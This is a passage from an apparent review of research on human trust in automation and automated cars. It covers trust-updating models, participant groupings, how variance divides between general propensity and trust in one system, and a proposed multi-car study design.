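Here *a* and *b* stand for the good and bad experience with automation in general that a person starts with. The weights *s* and *f* are how much each success and each failure adds. If everyone used the same weights, *a* and *b* would matter less with every trial, and people watching the same detector would end up with the same level of trust. If their weights differ, their trust may never converge. A trait's effect on initial trust could therefore fade while its effect on how people weigh failures persists.

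The researchers sorted participants by their average trust and by how well the formula fitted their ratings. They called 91 people "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was fairly high and followed the formula. Another 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust was low throughout, and 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung in ways the formula could not reproduce.

One failure weighed as much as about 15 successes for the average disbeliever, but slightly less than one success for the average Bayesian decision maker. The table shows the trust the formula gives for each group's average values.

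| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| After 100 trials, 66% reliable | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| After very many trials, 66% reliable | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| After 1,000 trials with 1 failure | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| After 10,000 trials with 10 failures | 0.99 | 0.92 |

This calculation is rough because it uses group averages, and the last three rows extrapolate far beyond the experiment. With a detector that fails often, the gap between the groups never closes. If disbelievers had used the other group's weights, they would have reached 0.35 after 100 trials instead of 0.15. With automation that almost never fails, the weight on failures hardly matters. The gap eventually closes, but slowly, because it takes a long time to outweigh the starting balance.

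How slowly the gap would close in a car depends on what drivers count as a trial. A commuter would reach 1,000 trials in weeks if every bend counts, but would take about two years if only whole trips do.

Judging by these studies, the direct influence of disposition probably fades with experience. The case for a lasting influence through the interpretation of failures is plausible but much weaker, because it also requires that a general trait determines how people weigh failures. Chung and Yang's questionnaires provide little evidence of that. On a five-point scale of trust propensity, Bayesian decision makers averaged 3.29, oscillators 3.13 and disbelievers 3.05. The differences were only marginally significant, and group membership accounted for less than 4% of the variation in propensity. The corresponding figure for high expectations of automation was about 7%. People evidently differ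 a lot in how they react to failures, but a propensity score barely predicts their reactions.

Seven of the 28 characteristics in the survey, including neuroticism and extraversion, differed significantly between the groups, whereas one or two would be expected to differ by chance. Chung and Yang used these seven to predict which group each person belonged to and were right 70% of the time. But 70% of participants were Bayesian decision makers, so assigning everyone to that group would have been just as accurate overall. Chung and Yang did correctly identify some of the disbelievers and oscillators, all of whom would have been missed that way. However, they had chosen the seven characteristics using data from all 130 people, including those on whom they then tested the prediction, so even this success is probably overstated.

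The groups did differ in behaviour. Disbelievers checked the photographs for themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. Their tracking suffered as a result, and they did not detect significantly more threats. Still, the detector was wrong a third of the time, so their distrust was not unreasonable.

#### Comfort in a simulated car

Drivers show different patterns too. In Schwarz, Brown and colleagues' *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (2017), 20 people used a highly automated car in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. They answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove, and rated their comfort 18 times over a practice drive and two half-hour drives. The car handled most situations by itself in one of the half-hour drives, and prompted the driver to take over every time in the other.

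A cluster analysis identified three groups of drivers. Some were about as comfortable at the start as at the end, some grew comfortable slowly over all three drives, and the rest started out uneasy, improved for a while and then levelled off. Age, gender and the order in which drivers experienced the two versions of the automation had no significant effect on how comfort developed.

Comfort is only a stand-in for trust, since a driver can be comfortable because the ride is smooth or because the simulator can't hurt them. Schwarz and colleagues chose to divide 20 people into three clusters and didn't measure general propensity to trust, so drivers who were comfortable from the start may have had a trusting disposition, experience with cruise control or a liking for simulators. But the researchers did have each driver use two versions of the automation, which most studies of trust don't do.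 Checking whether the drivers who were most comfortable with one version were also the most comfortable with the other would give a first hint of how far such reactions generalise.

### Propensity may be learned as well

Separating the trait from learned trust also depends on where the trait comes from. *Trust in automated vehicles* notes that dispositional trust exists before a driver uses a particular system, but it could still come from earlier systems. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, on fully automated cars, lists early trust-related experiences among the sources of propensity to trust. *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, on trust in automated vehicles for roads and pavements, also traces propensity partly to experiences during a person's development. *Remotely seeing is believing* adds that dispositional factors tend to persist, but long-term experience can change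 them.

On this view, propensity is also learned trust, but it comes from experience with many machines and applies to machines in general. Someone who has used reliable machines all their life would probably trust a new one more readily than someone who grew up with a boiler that kept breaking down. Rotter thought of trust in people in much the same way.

Such a score could still look stable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person's general trust in machines is the average of their trust in ten familiar ones, each rated from 1 to 5. If a new car raises their trust in one of the ten by 2 points, their general trust rises by only 0.2 points. That is less than a third of the usual spread between people on Merritt's propensity scale, so the change would barely show in a retest a year later.

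Researchers could look for such a shift by measuring propensity to trust in drivers before and after several months with a partially automated car, and in people without one over the same period. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.65 and a retest correlation of 0.8, detecting a difference of 0.2 points would require about 70 people in each group.

Experience with machines is unlikely to fully explain a person's general tendency to trust automation. In *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, trust in automation was related to trust in people, and experience with machines does not obviously explain that relationship.

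Whether a driver's disposition was inborn or learned makes little difference when predicting how they will treat a new car, as long as they already had it and it applies to more than one machine. The origin matters more with owners, because their answers may partly reflect the car they already supervise.

### Thirty per cent or sixty

Most studies of trust in driving use one system, and this makes it easy to mistake learned trust for a trait. Suppose that many drivers rate their trust in several partially automated cars on several days. Set aside any differences between the cars on which all the drivers agree. In this invented example, the rest of the variance in the ratings divides into three parts:

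- 30% belongs to the person across systems. Some drivers trust every car more than other drivers do.
- 30% belongs to the person with one system. A driver may trust the Volvo more than their general level would suggest, and do so every time.
- 40% belongs to the occasion and to error, such as a bad night's sleep or a carelessly ticked box.

A researcher who has only one of these cars will find that drivers' trust ratings on two different days correlate at 0.60. Drivers' general disposition to trust and their view of this particular car both persist from day to day, so the researcher can't separate them using these data. Half of the stable 60% of the variance reflects the general trait, and the other half is specific to that car. If the same people also rated a different car, their ratings of the two would correlate at only 0.30.

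Asking more often about the same car doesn't solve the problem. Averaging four ratings cuts the occasion and error part from 0.40 to 0.10, which makes the average very reliable:

(0.30 + 0.30) ÷ (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.86

Yet general disposition makes up only 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 43%, of the variance in that average, and no number of further ratings could raise it above 50%. If each driver instead rated four cars once each, the part that belongs to particular cars would shrink as well:

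0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.075 + 0.10) = 0.63

Spreading the same number of ratings across several cars measures the trait considerably better and gives propensity questionnaires a fairer test. In this example, even a perfect questionnaire could correlate at no more than √0.30, or 0.55, with a single rating of one car, and at no more than √0.63, or 0.79, with the average across four cars.

If drivers rate each of several cars only once, the researcher can't tell a lasting view of one car from a passing mood. The table shows how the same ratings would look under each design.

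| Design | What the researcher can see |
|---|---|
| One car, one occasion | Differences between people, with no way to divide them |
| One car, several occasions | 60% stable, 40% changing |
| Several cars, one occasion each | 30% general, 70% everything else |
| Several cars, several occasions each | 30% general, 30% about one car, 40% changing |

### A design that could tell them apart

Participants would complete a propensity scale before seeing any of the cars. They would then rate their trust in each car just before first using it and again after each of several drives. The researchers could use the rating before first use to tell how much of a driver's lasting preference for one car existed beforehand, perhaps because of the brand or a news report, and how much the drives added.

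The drives with different cars should take place on different days. If a driver rated every car in one afternoon, a good mood could raise all the ratings and look like disposition. The order of the cars should also be randomized for each driver, because trust can carry over from one vehicle to the next. *The future of mobility-as-a-service* examines this carryover. If everyone drove the best car first, what they learned from it would affect their ratings of the others.

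Drivers who habitually give everything high ratings would look the same as drivers with a general disposition to trust cars. To tell them apart, the researchers would need ratings of a few things unrelated to machines or, better, a record of what drivers do, such as where they look. If trust in car A predicts how much drivers look away in car A but not in car B, it is trust learned from A. If it predicts both equally well, it mostly reflects something the drivers bring to any car.

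Twenty drivers would be too few to distinguish an observed correlation of 0.30 between two cars from one of 0.60 between two days with the same car. The 95% confidence intervals would be −0.16 to 0.66 and 0.21 to 0.82, which overlap widely. With 100 drivers, they would be 0.11 to 0.47 and 0.46 to 0.71, which hardly overlap. Testing each of those drivers in three cars, on three days per car, would take 900 drives, which helps explain why researchers usually run smaller studies.

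No published driving study appears to meet all these conditions. Hergeth's team compared the three layers of trust as correlates of gaze, but that comparison does not show how far a driver's trust extends to other cars. Three other studies each meet some of the conditions:

| Study | General propensity | Systems per driver | Rating before first use | Repeated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulm experiments (2019) | Not reported | One | Yes | 11 or 12 in one session |
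| Schwarz and colleagues | Not measured | Two versions of the automation | No, first rated during practice | 18 over three drives |
| Walker and colleagues (2018), Dutch ministry employees | One question about new technology | Two cars | Yes | Three, the last after two weeks |

The researchers at the Technical University of Munich have propensity scores and data from repeated drives. But each participant drove with only one system, so the researchers could estimate the combined 60% but not how much of it comes from the trait rather than from trust learned from that system.
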